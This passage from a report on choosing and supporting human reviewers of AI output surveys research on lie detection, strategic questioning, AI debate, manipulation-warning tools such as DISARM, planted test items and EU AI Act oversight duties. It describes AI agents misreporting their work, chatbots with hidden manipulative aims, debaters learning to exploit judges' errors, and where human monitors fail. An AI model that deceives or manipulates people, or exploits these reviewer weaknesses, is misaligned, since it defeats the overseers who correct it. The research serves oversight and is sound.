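| What people say, such as how detailed or logical the account is | 7 | 0.65 | 7 points |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 4 points |
| Body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 | 3 points |
| Feedback on right and wrong answers only | 4 | 0.19 | 2 points |

The small average effect of feedback came mainly from one experiment, and without that experiment it was 0.06. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) later also found no benefit, using clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the show's final round, two contestants nearly always promise to split a large prize, then secretly choose whether to split it or try to steal it all. Viewers who were told after each of 20 clips what the contestant had chosen predicted the choices no better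 than viewers who were not told. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise, since feedback can't teach people to use cues that barely exist.

Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported truths and lies separately. In these, training improved accuracy on lies (g = 0.42) but made no reliable difference on truths (0.06). If training had only made people more suspicious, they should have got worse at recognising truths, so the average suggests some real skill. But courses that taught signs of honesty much improved accuracy on truths (0.78), while those that taught signs of lying did not (−0.05). In another experiment, people who were taught useless signs of either lying or honesty shifted their verdicts strongly towards whichever they had learned to look for. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore probably a change in response bias, meaning how readily people call a statement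 a lie.

Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while longer ones had effects of 0.39 to 0.49. Written instructions worked, with or without a lecture, but lectures or videos alone did not. The benefit was almost twice as large in published experiments as in unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the true average may be below the estimated 0.33. Results varied widely. Training in the Reid technique clearly reduced accuracy in one experiment and greatly improved it in another.

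The courses that work best teach people to judge what others say, but they would probably help least with AI text. They teach people to trust detailed, orderly accounts, and language models can produce such accounts whether or not the content is true. A course for people who review AI output would have to teach signs found in that output, as the half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts did with AI-made images, and it would need updating as models change.

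### Making liars give themselves away

Most people in these experiments, trained or not, only watched or read. An interviewer can also ask questions, and a well-chosen one can produce a cue that would not otherwise exist.

The best-developed method of this kind is the strategic use of evidence, in which interviewers ask for a suspect's account before revealing the evidence they have. Suppose a wallet has gone missing from a briefcase and the police have a suspect's fingerprints from the case. The interviewer first asks what the suspect did in the room and whether he touched anything. An innocent person who moved the case will probably say so, while a guilty one is more likely to leave out or deny touching it. The guilty suspect's story then contradicts the fingerprints, which is a far stronger cue than a nervous manner. If the interviewer had mentioned the fingerprints first, he could have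 invented an innocent reason for them, such as having moved the case to reach a shelf.

In 2006, Maria Hartwig and her colleagues tested this method with 82 Swedish police trainees, each of whom interviewed one person about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the method were right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had not. Both groups had the same evidence and similar professional experience, so the difference came from how they used the evidence. The 29-point gain is several times what ordinary training achieves.

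In 2014, Timothy Levine's team, which had criticised the field for having judges only watch, reported experiments on questioning. An experienced interrogator interviewed 33 students who might have cheated in a trivia game and judged all 33 correctly. When 136 other students watched the recordings, they were right 79% of the time. Five more experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right 98% of the time. Students who watched a sample of those interviews were right 94% of the time.

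These students had no special experience and could not ask questions, yet they did far better than the usual 54%. Expert questioning had produced answers that almost anyone could interpret. The experts' skill seems to lie at least partly in asking questions, which a test of passive judgement would miss. Because no novices conducted interviews, the experiments can't show whether a layperson with a good list of questions would do as well. Working as an interviewer isn't enough by itself, since the professionals did poorly in the other trivia-game experiment.

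#### Judging by detail alone

A much simpler procedure, which Bruno Verschuere and colleagues called "use the best", is to ignore everything except the best available cue. In nine studies published in 2023, they told some participants to judge only how detailed an account was, meaning how fully it described people, places, actions and times. These participants correctly told lies from truths 59% to 79% of the time, while those free to use any cue performed at chance.

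The rule may work partly because one cue is easier to apply consistently than ten. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, people had little to gain from choosing better cues and more to gain from applying them the same way every time. The rule's success also shows that detail can be a better guide than its average correlation with lying suggests, at least for the kinds of account in these studies.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) puts human accuracy at around 70% with methods such as strategic interviewing, judging by detail and systematic scoring of transcripts. The paper adds that 70% is often considered too low for sensitive decisions, and that interviewing and scoring take a lot of time.

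#### Which methods could work on an AI?

Judging AI output by its level of detail would be a poor rule, but relying on one good cue may still help if the model can't easily fake it. For example, a reviewer could ignore how thorough a coding agent's report sounds and check only whether the log records the tests.

Interviewers also try to make lying harder by asking for a story in reverse order or asking questions the suspect won't have prepared for. These techniques exploit the limits of human memory and attention, so they are less promising with a model that has the whole conversation in its context.

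The strategic use of evidence looks more suitable. Before mentioning that she has the log, a reviewer could ask the agent which tests it ran, in what order and with what results, then compare its answers with the record. The method depends on withholding the fact that she has the log, because the agent could otherwise fit its answers to it. A contradiction would prove that the report was wrong but not that the agent had tried to mislead, because a model can also be mistaken about what it did. The reviewer also needs the evidence itself. Questions about access logs did not help the *RogueAI* players, who had no log to check.

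All this is inference from experiments with human suspects, who may respond to questioning in ways a model would not.

### Debate

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out weaknesses, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of the right questions. The first promising results with human judges came from tests of reading comprehension. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

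The debaters in both experiments had evidence that the judge lacked, and quoting it could settle the matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge assess it.

#### Non-experts judging specialist science

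Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

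Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, they might decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words. After reading it, participants answered again. In the consultancy condition, only one copy argued for one of the statements.

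| Procedure | Right before | Right after the AI arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, with the final question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion between people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
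| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests), but it probably overstates how much debate helps. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would produce about 46, so this group began with an unusually low score, and people who are partly guessing tend to score closer to 50% when they answer again. On its own, the score after debate is not reliably better than guessing, and it is only 9 percentage points above the final score after consultancy, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

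Before they talked, 127 people in the discussion groups had also read a debate and answered again. If we add them to the first group, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%, which is reliably better than guessing. So debate seems to have helped non-experts, though probably somewhat less than the main comparison suggests, and they still got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

After a debate, people's more confident answers were more often right, unlike in most research on lie detection. Individual judges and discussion groups together got 61% of all answers right, and 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the answers. An organisation could use such a threshold to decide which cases need another look, but a quarter of the most confident answers would still be wrong. People who were unsure before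 the debate improved about 4 points more than confident ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one person. Voting without discussion produced the highest scores. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from answers participants had already given, so voting required no extra work from participants. Giving confident people more weight raised the result from 62.5% to 65.3%, but that is only two more correct groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting is better than an equal vote.

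When participants read a debate on one subject and then answered a question on a related one, 58.4% were right, which is not reliably above chance. It is therefore unclear whether a debate corrects the underlying belief or only the answer being debated.

#### When a critic doesn't help

Adding an opponent doesn't always make an AI judge more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

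Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. They had one AI model solve a programming or logic problem and another criticise or endorse the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and measured success with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings under the main instructions, compared with showing the judge only the first model's output, but made no reliable difference in the other two.

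In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. These judges wrongly approved bad solutions 7 to 10 points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the judges had the critic's opinion, they tended to summarise it and checked the work much less. With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis, and it may not hold for human judges. But a reviewer who already defers to a model when unsure could easily defer to the model's critic too.

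When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement, the judges did about as well. One independent critique might therefore provide most of the benefit in less time, at least when the reviewer can check its claims against the problem itself.

Training debaters to win also risks teaching them to exploit the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened with a weaker AI judge, even though the training improved accuracy on mathematical problems. People also make mistakes that can be exploited, as Irving and Askell warned.

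These experiments suggest that debate can help laypeople, but none of them compared human judges by profession, so they can't show whether lawyers, scientists or detectives would judge the same debates better.

### An AI lie detector as an adviser

An accurate lie detector could help reviewers more than a debate does, if they follow its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues tested this with 373 people and a pretend detector. Each participant read ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them deceptive, along with the detector's verdict and confidence level for each. The researchers knew which accounts were deceptive, so they could set the verdicts to be right either 54% or 89% of the time, and they told participants the accuracy rate.

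They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Detector alone | People advised by it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Poor detector | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People advised by the accurate detector did much worse than they would have by copying it. They were especially reluctant to accept its "deceptive" ratings. On a 100-point scale, they moved these an average of 17 points towards honesty, but moved its "truthful" ratings only 3 points towards deception. They also moved further from its "deceptive" ratings when its confidence was high.

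The scale partly explains that last result, because someone who always gives moderate ratings will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one, whether or not they object to the detector's confidence. But this would apply to both kinds of verdict, and people's ratings departed further from the detector's as its confidence grew only when its verdict was "deceptive". Participants who believed they were better than the detector also departed from it more (a correlation of 0.34).

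The accurate detector still helped a lot. Under the usual assumptions, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and 0.57 to about 0.25, almost exactly the laboratory average for people without help. The experiment had no group without a detector, but if people advised by the poor detector are a fair substitute, accurate advice roughly quadrupled people's ability to tell lies from truths, as measured by d′. No profession has shown an advantage of that size when its members judged the same recordings as laypeople.

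Real detectors are less dependable than this pretend one. Loconte and colleagues report accuracies from 60% to 90% for existing programs, which often fail on kinds of statement they were not trained on. In an earlier experiment they describe, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell back to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

People may be less reluctant to accept accusations against an AI than against a person. Loconte and colleagues suggest that their participants were reluctant partly because calling someone a liar has social consequences. Flagging a model's answer doesn't insult anyone, although it may delay a project or annoy the colleague who wants the answer approved.

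#### Advice before or after judgement

The timing of the advice also matters. In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a computer program to predict which *Golden Balls* contestants would steal. The 597 participants each watched 20 clips. For two of the three groups, the researchers flagged four clips where the program was most certain, and three of the flags were right.

Participants who saw the program's flags before watching the clip became more accurate. The gap between their predictions for contestants flagged as likely to steal and those flagged as likely to split grew more than fivefold. Flags shown after the clip had much less influence and did not reliably improve accuracy. Participants who saw the flags afterward tended to rely on their own opinion and to think they were at least as accurate as the program.

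Showing a tool's advice first is therefore a good way to get people to use it when it performs better than they do. But this also makes the tool's mistakes more dangerous, as when wrong suggestions misled radiologists who saw them alongside the image. A reviewer meant to be an independent check should give her own verdict before seeing the tool's, even though she may then be too slow to change her mind.

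### Warnings about manipulation

Software can also monitor a conversation and warn people about manipulation as it happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested one such tool, AI Watchdog, an animated dog beside the chat that barked when a separate AI model detected a trick. It named the suspected trick and prompted the person to reconsider. Most participants in the experiment flagged none of the chatbot's tricks, but some kinds of help still changed what people did.

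| Kind of help | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing before the conversation | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing an example of a trick | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only dismissible warnings made a reliable difference compared with no help. In one task, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than a nearby alternative. Half the people without help chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible warnings. Making people write a reply worked no better, but each group had only 30 people, so any ranking of the kinds of help is uncertain.

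The warnings reduced the chatbot's influence, but people who received them flagged no more tricks than the group without help and did not report more manipulation afterwards. The warnings may have worked simply by making people pause before they chose. If so, testing whether reviewers can name manipulative tactics would miss some of what protects them.

The tool was also inaccurate. About a third of the dismissible warnings appeared on messages that Poonsiriwong and colleagues had not planned to be manipulative. They measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so it is unclear whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

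*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more explicit tool. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and the aim it served.

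People's belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller rise. People using DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (d = −0.84). They were less willing to act on its advice, but this effect was smaller (d = −0.52), so some people seem to have distrusted the chatbot without fully rejecting its advice.

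Even with the labels, people carried on with the conversation without openly resisting in about 40% of their messages. They disputed the chatbot's claims in 28% of messages but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who more often carried on without resisting tended to move further towards the chatbot's view (a correlation of 0.28), though this can't show that arguing back protected the others.

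A plain notice that the chatbot might be manipulative could have produced some of the effect. The experiment can't rule this out because no group saw only the notice. It also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad or just more suspicious of everything the chatbot said.

The main obstacle to using DISARM outside the laboratory is that its labels came from the manipulative chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface displayed that plan, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 out of 1. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the researchers abandoned it. A working version would need a much better classifier, and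 its mistakes could make DISARM protect people less than it did in the experiment.

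## How should an organisation choose people for review roles?

An organisation can choose reviewers using what psychologists who study hiring call a work-sample test. It gives applicants a mix of misleading and sound outputs from the AI system they would review, and hires the people who are best at telling which are misleading. The usual alternative is to hire by job title, in the hope that a former detective or a senior engineer already has the skill.

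### How well does each method predict performance?

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarised meta-analyses of the methods employers use to choose staff. It estimated each method's validity, the correlation between people's scores and their overall job performance. The last column, calculated from those estimates, shows how often the higher-scoring of two candidates would be the better worker.

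| Method | Validity | Better candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Of these methods, counting years of experience is the closest to hiring by job title, and it is barely better than chance. A job title also shows someone's occupation, but detectives and laypeople were about equally accurate when they judged the same lies.

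Work samples are also far from perfect. A widely cited 1998 review put their validity at 0.54, but Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of people in their studies. Validity also varies between workplaces. In about nine settings out of ten, a work sample's validity should be at least 0.21, while the validity of years of experience can fall slightly below zero.

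These figures cover jobs in general, and judging performance is unusually hard in review work. A supervisor who believes the same false answers as a reviewer will think the reviewer is doing well. A test with known answers avoids this problem.

Work samples can also make a workforce less diverse. The average gap between white and Black candidates' scores was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews. An employer could therefore combine work samples with a structured interview, for example by asking every applicant to describe a time when they rejected work that a colleague wanted approved.

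Airports already select some reviewers this way. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a test of 256 X-ray images of bags, half of which contain a gun or a knife. Some weapons are rotated or partly hidden by other objects. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples don't suit jobs people learn after they are hired, but most applicants already know what a knife looks like. The test measures how well they cope with awkward views and cluttered bags, a skill that training improves only partly.

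According to a 2012 newsletter from CASRA, a screening research centre that promotes the test, people with higher scores later found more of the fake threats planted in real baggage checks. The newsletter also reports that even screeners with several years' experience differed greatly in how well they coped with difficult images.

### How long does the test need to be?

Suppose an ordinary applicant would be right 54% of the time, the average for judging human lies, and a better one 60% of the time. The employer wants an 80% chance of recognising the better applicant and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of judgements required is

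n = [(1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / 0.06]² ≈ 540

In this calculation, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.06 is the difference in accuracy. At a minute per item, the test would take nine hours. Comparing two applicants with each other, rather than comparing one with a known average, would require about 1,070 judgements from each applicant.

A short test mostly selects lucky people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are right 60% of the time and the other 900 are right 54% of the time. On a 20-item test that requires at least 15 correct answers, about 13 of the better applicants and 41 of the others will pass. On a 540-item test with a pass mark of about 58%, roughly 80 of the better applicants and 22 of the others will pass.

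Larger differences show up much sooner.

| Applicant's true accuracy | Judgements needed to tell it from 54% |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 540 |
| 65% | about 160 |
| 75% | about 40 |
| 90% | about 13 |

Organisations need long tests mainly where even the best applicants have only a small advantage, as in judging from demeanour whether someone is lying. Where reviewers can learn good cues, as with AI-written articles in 2024, a few dozen items can identify skilled people. An employer could start with a short test and give those who pass a longer one with new items, which is roughly how Russell and colleagues found their expert readers. Only the second score should count, because some people will have passed the first test partly by luck.

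The test should resemble the job, with the same AI system, time limits and access to logs. It should include cases where the AI is confidently wrong and plenty of sound items, including some that look odd. The employer can then calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a candidate distinguishes faulty items from sound ones, and not just a hit rate.

The employer also has to know the right answers, which is hard for the most important work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that on hard-to-supervise research tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct. If experts wrote the answer key by voting, the test would reward applicants who share the experts' mistakes. A safer method is to start with sound work and insert a known flaw, or to use old questions that an experiment has since settled. Such a test may still favour people who are good at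 finding the kinds of flaw its designers thought of.

### What happens when 1% of outputs mislead?

A test with equal numbers of misleading and sound items measures skill efficiently but gives a poor idea of daily work, where misleading items may be much rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 outputs, 100 of them misleading, and each flagged output takes 15 minutes to investigate. The table compares two such reviewers. The first has the average hit and false alarm rates that Bond and DePaulo measured for people judging human lies. The second matches the frequent users of language models in Russell and colleagues' first test.

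| | Average judge of lies | Frequent user of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47% | 92.7% |
| False alarm rate | 39% | 3.3% |
| Misleading outputs flagged | 47 | 93 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 3,861 | 327 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1% | about 22% |
| Time spent on flags | 977 hours | 105 hours |
| Time per misleading output found | about 21 hours | just over 1 hour |

Picking outputs at random would also be right 1% of the time, so the average judge's flags are almost worthless. The frequent user's flags are useful, although nearly four in five are wrong. But those rates come from recognising AI-written articles, and nobody has shown that people can detect misleading outputs that well.

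When misleading outputs are this rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of flags more than catching every misleading output does. If the frequent user's hit rate rose to 100%, 23% of the flags would be correct. If the false alarm rate were halved instead, 36% would be correct.

Making the average judge more suspicious would not help much. If this judge's skill stayed the same but the hit rate rose from 47% to 57%, the false alarm rate would rise from 39% to about 49%. The judge would find ten more misleading outputs but raise about 980 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if missing one misleading output is worse than checking 98 sound ones. It might be worse when the output is a command that could destroy a company's records, but not when it is a slightly too favourable restaurant recommendation.

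False alarms can also make colleagues less willing to investigate. If 99 of a reviewer's 100 complaints are unfounded, colleagues may stop reading them and miss the valid one. A second reviewer can filter out many false alarms. If an equally skilled person who made independent mistakes checked the frequent user's 420 flags, they would confirm the flags on about 86 misleading outputs and only 11 sound ones. In practice, the two would probably share some blind spots. The second reviewer should not see the first one's reasons before making a judgement.

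### Keeping reviewers alert

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can recognise them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they had practised with feedback and knew what proportion were cancerous.

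Pooling votes made this slightly worse. If each reviewer has a chance p of recognising a cancerous cell, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three succeeds with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p only if p is above one half, so adding reviewers helps when most of them would catch a given target and hurts when most would miss it.

UK AISI's list of open research problems includes how auditors of AI agents can stay attentive when failures are rare. Long sessions may make this harder. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after approving fifty or more requests. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but researchers know little about how performance changes over that period, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.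 An employer could compare reviewers' results early and late in a shift and set breaks accordingly.

The workload also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

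#### Planting test items

Many airports keep screeners alert with threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. Screeners soon learn whether they caught it, and the airport records their hit rates. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries require this software, and airports also use it to identify weak screeners.

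An organisation that reviews AI outputs could likewise slip known misleading ones into the normal queue and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. This would give reviewers the prompt, clear feedback that their work rarely provides. The queue should include known sound outputs too, because planting only misleading ones would reveal misses but not false alarms. If a planted output is a dangerous command, the software must prevent it from running even if a reviewer approves it.

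Epping and colleagues tested how common the planted targets should be. They had 290 people on a commercial labelling platform judge cell images and compete for small prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the rest, 20% were cancerous. When 20% of the known images were cancerous too, people missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

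Planting many targets therefore seems to make people more suspicious, but not necessarily more skilled. When 1% of real outputs are misleading, the harm from extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more misleading outputs.

Some of the participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues then used the known images to correct the probabilities:

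ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. The number α makes ratings more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. Correcting each person's ratings separately raised individual miss rates to almost 60% in the group that saw few planted targets. But the averages of nine people's corrected ratings were consistently too low, so a second correction to those averages could reduce the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. When nine people answered yes or no instead, they missed 28%.

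An employer could try the same method with ratings of AI outputs. It would work only if reviewers' ratings already contained useful information, as the ratings of cells did, and if the planted items resembled the real ones.

Planted tests need to resemble real threats, and even at airports some projected images look artificial. A screener can learn to notice the fakes and still miss real weapons. Planted AI outputs have the same problem, especially if someone makes them by ordering a model to lie. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of threats and pooling enough results before judging anyone.

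An employer may need as many as 96 planted items to estimate a reviewer's hit rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. If a reviewer reads 100 outputs a day and two are planted, the employer would have to pool results from nearly ten working weeks. One week provides only ten planted items, and a manager who judged the reviewer on those would mostly be measuring luck.

#### Testing again when the model changes

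A reviewer's score with one AI system may not predict how well they do with another. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by four commercial face recognition programs, and the rate at which they accepted false matches varied nearly twofold between programs. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to detect. A better language model could likewise make fewer errors but more convincing ones.

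No study shows how often to retest people who review language models. A sensible minimum is to retest them before they start work on a new model or a major update, since one of Russell and colleagues' best readers detected none of the disguised articles from a newer model. A test of about 40 new items would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 75% to 54%. Between tests, test items planted in the reviewers' regular work can reveal slower changes, if the items come from the model currently in use.

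### Putting a team together

Different kinds of expertise suit different kinds of evidence. Subject experts are most useful when the flaw is in the subject matter, as when senior radiology residents recognised risk estimates that contradicted the written findings. Subject experts should record their own answer before seeing the AI's. People who have studied many labelled outputs from a model are better able to notice recurring patterns in them. They could also keep the library of planted items up to date.

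A trained questioner is most useful when there is a record to compare with an agent's account, as in the interview technique called strategic use of evidence. UK AISI still lists it as an open question whether people can better judge the accuracy of a stronger model's answers when they can question it.

An employer can see which reviewers complement each other by giving everyone the same items and recording which ones each person catches. Suppose Dana catches 80 of 100 misleading outputs. Eli catches 75, all of which Dana also caught, while Farah catches only 50, including 15 that Dana missed. Dana and Farah together catch 95, compared with 80 for Dana and Eli. Farah is therefore the better second hire, despite her lower score, unless she adds too many false alarms. No experiment has tested a team chosen this way.

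Reviewers also need timely access to the signs of a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this separately from the reviewer's ability to notice those signs. If an agent's log is missing, an employer will gain more by providing the log than by hiring a more talented person to read the agent's report.

### Is there still a case for hiring police or analysts?

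Police officers and intelligence analysts may have useful habits that lie detection experiments don't measure. Investigators know how to preserve evidence, follow a procedure when nothing seems wrong, and write a record that someone else can check. They may also be more willing to accuse, which matters because noticing a problem doesn't help if the reviewer keeps quiet. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to accept a fairly accurate detector's result when it indicated that someone was lying.

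This argument depends on the organisation's main problem being poor records or reluctance to object. If reviewers can't recognise misleading outputs, better records won't help. The investigator's habits would also have to carry over from suspects and case files to software logs, which no experiment has shown. Her willingness to accuse would have to come from good evidence rather than the extra suspicion that some studies found in police, which would mostly add false alarms.

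Even if all this is true, there may be cheaper remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that how people interpret what they see depends partly on how difficult or risky it seems to intervene. An employer can make intervening easier and safer to some extent, for instance by promising not to penalise reasonable objections or by giving reviewers the authority to stop a project. It can also teach a programmer to keep records. A fair way to choose reviewers is to give investigators and other applicants the same case, then score whether they find the problem, report it and document it well enough for a colleague to confirm.

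### What European law requires

In the European Commission's text of the European Union's AI Act, *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as some software that ranks job applicants, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The Act does not prescribe an occupation or a test for these people. Organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, but this helps reviewers only if they can read the logs.

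*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, concerns how providers design and supply such systems. A system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

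These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not change the wording on competence and automation bias.

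It did weaken a more general duty that already applies. Organisations that provide or use AI must take steps to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* doubts that authorities can easily enforce the awareness requirement. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Awareness alone may also achieve little. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating language models still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

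Companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of competent oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The chart shows who holds the job, but a work-sample test and planted items would measure how often that person catches misleading outputs and how often they object to sound ones.
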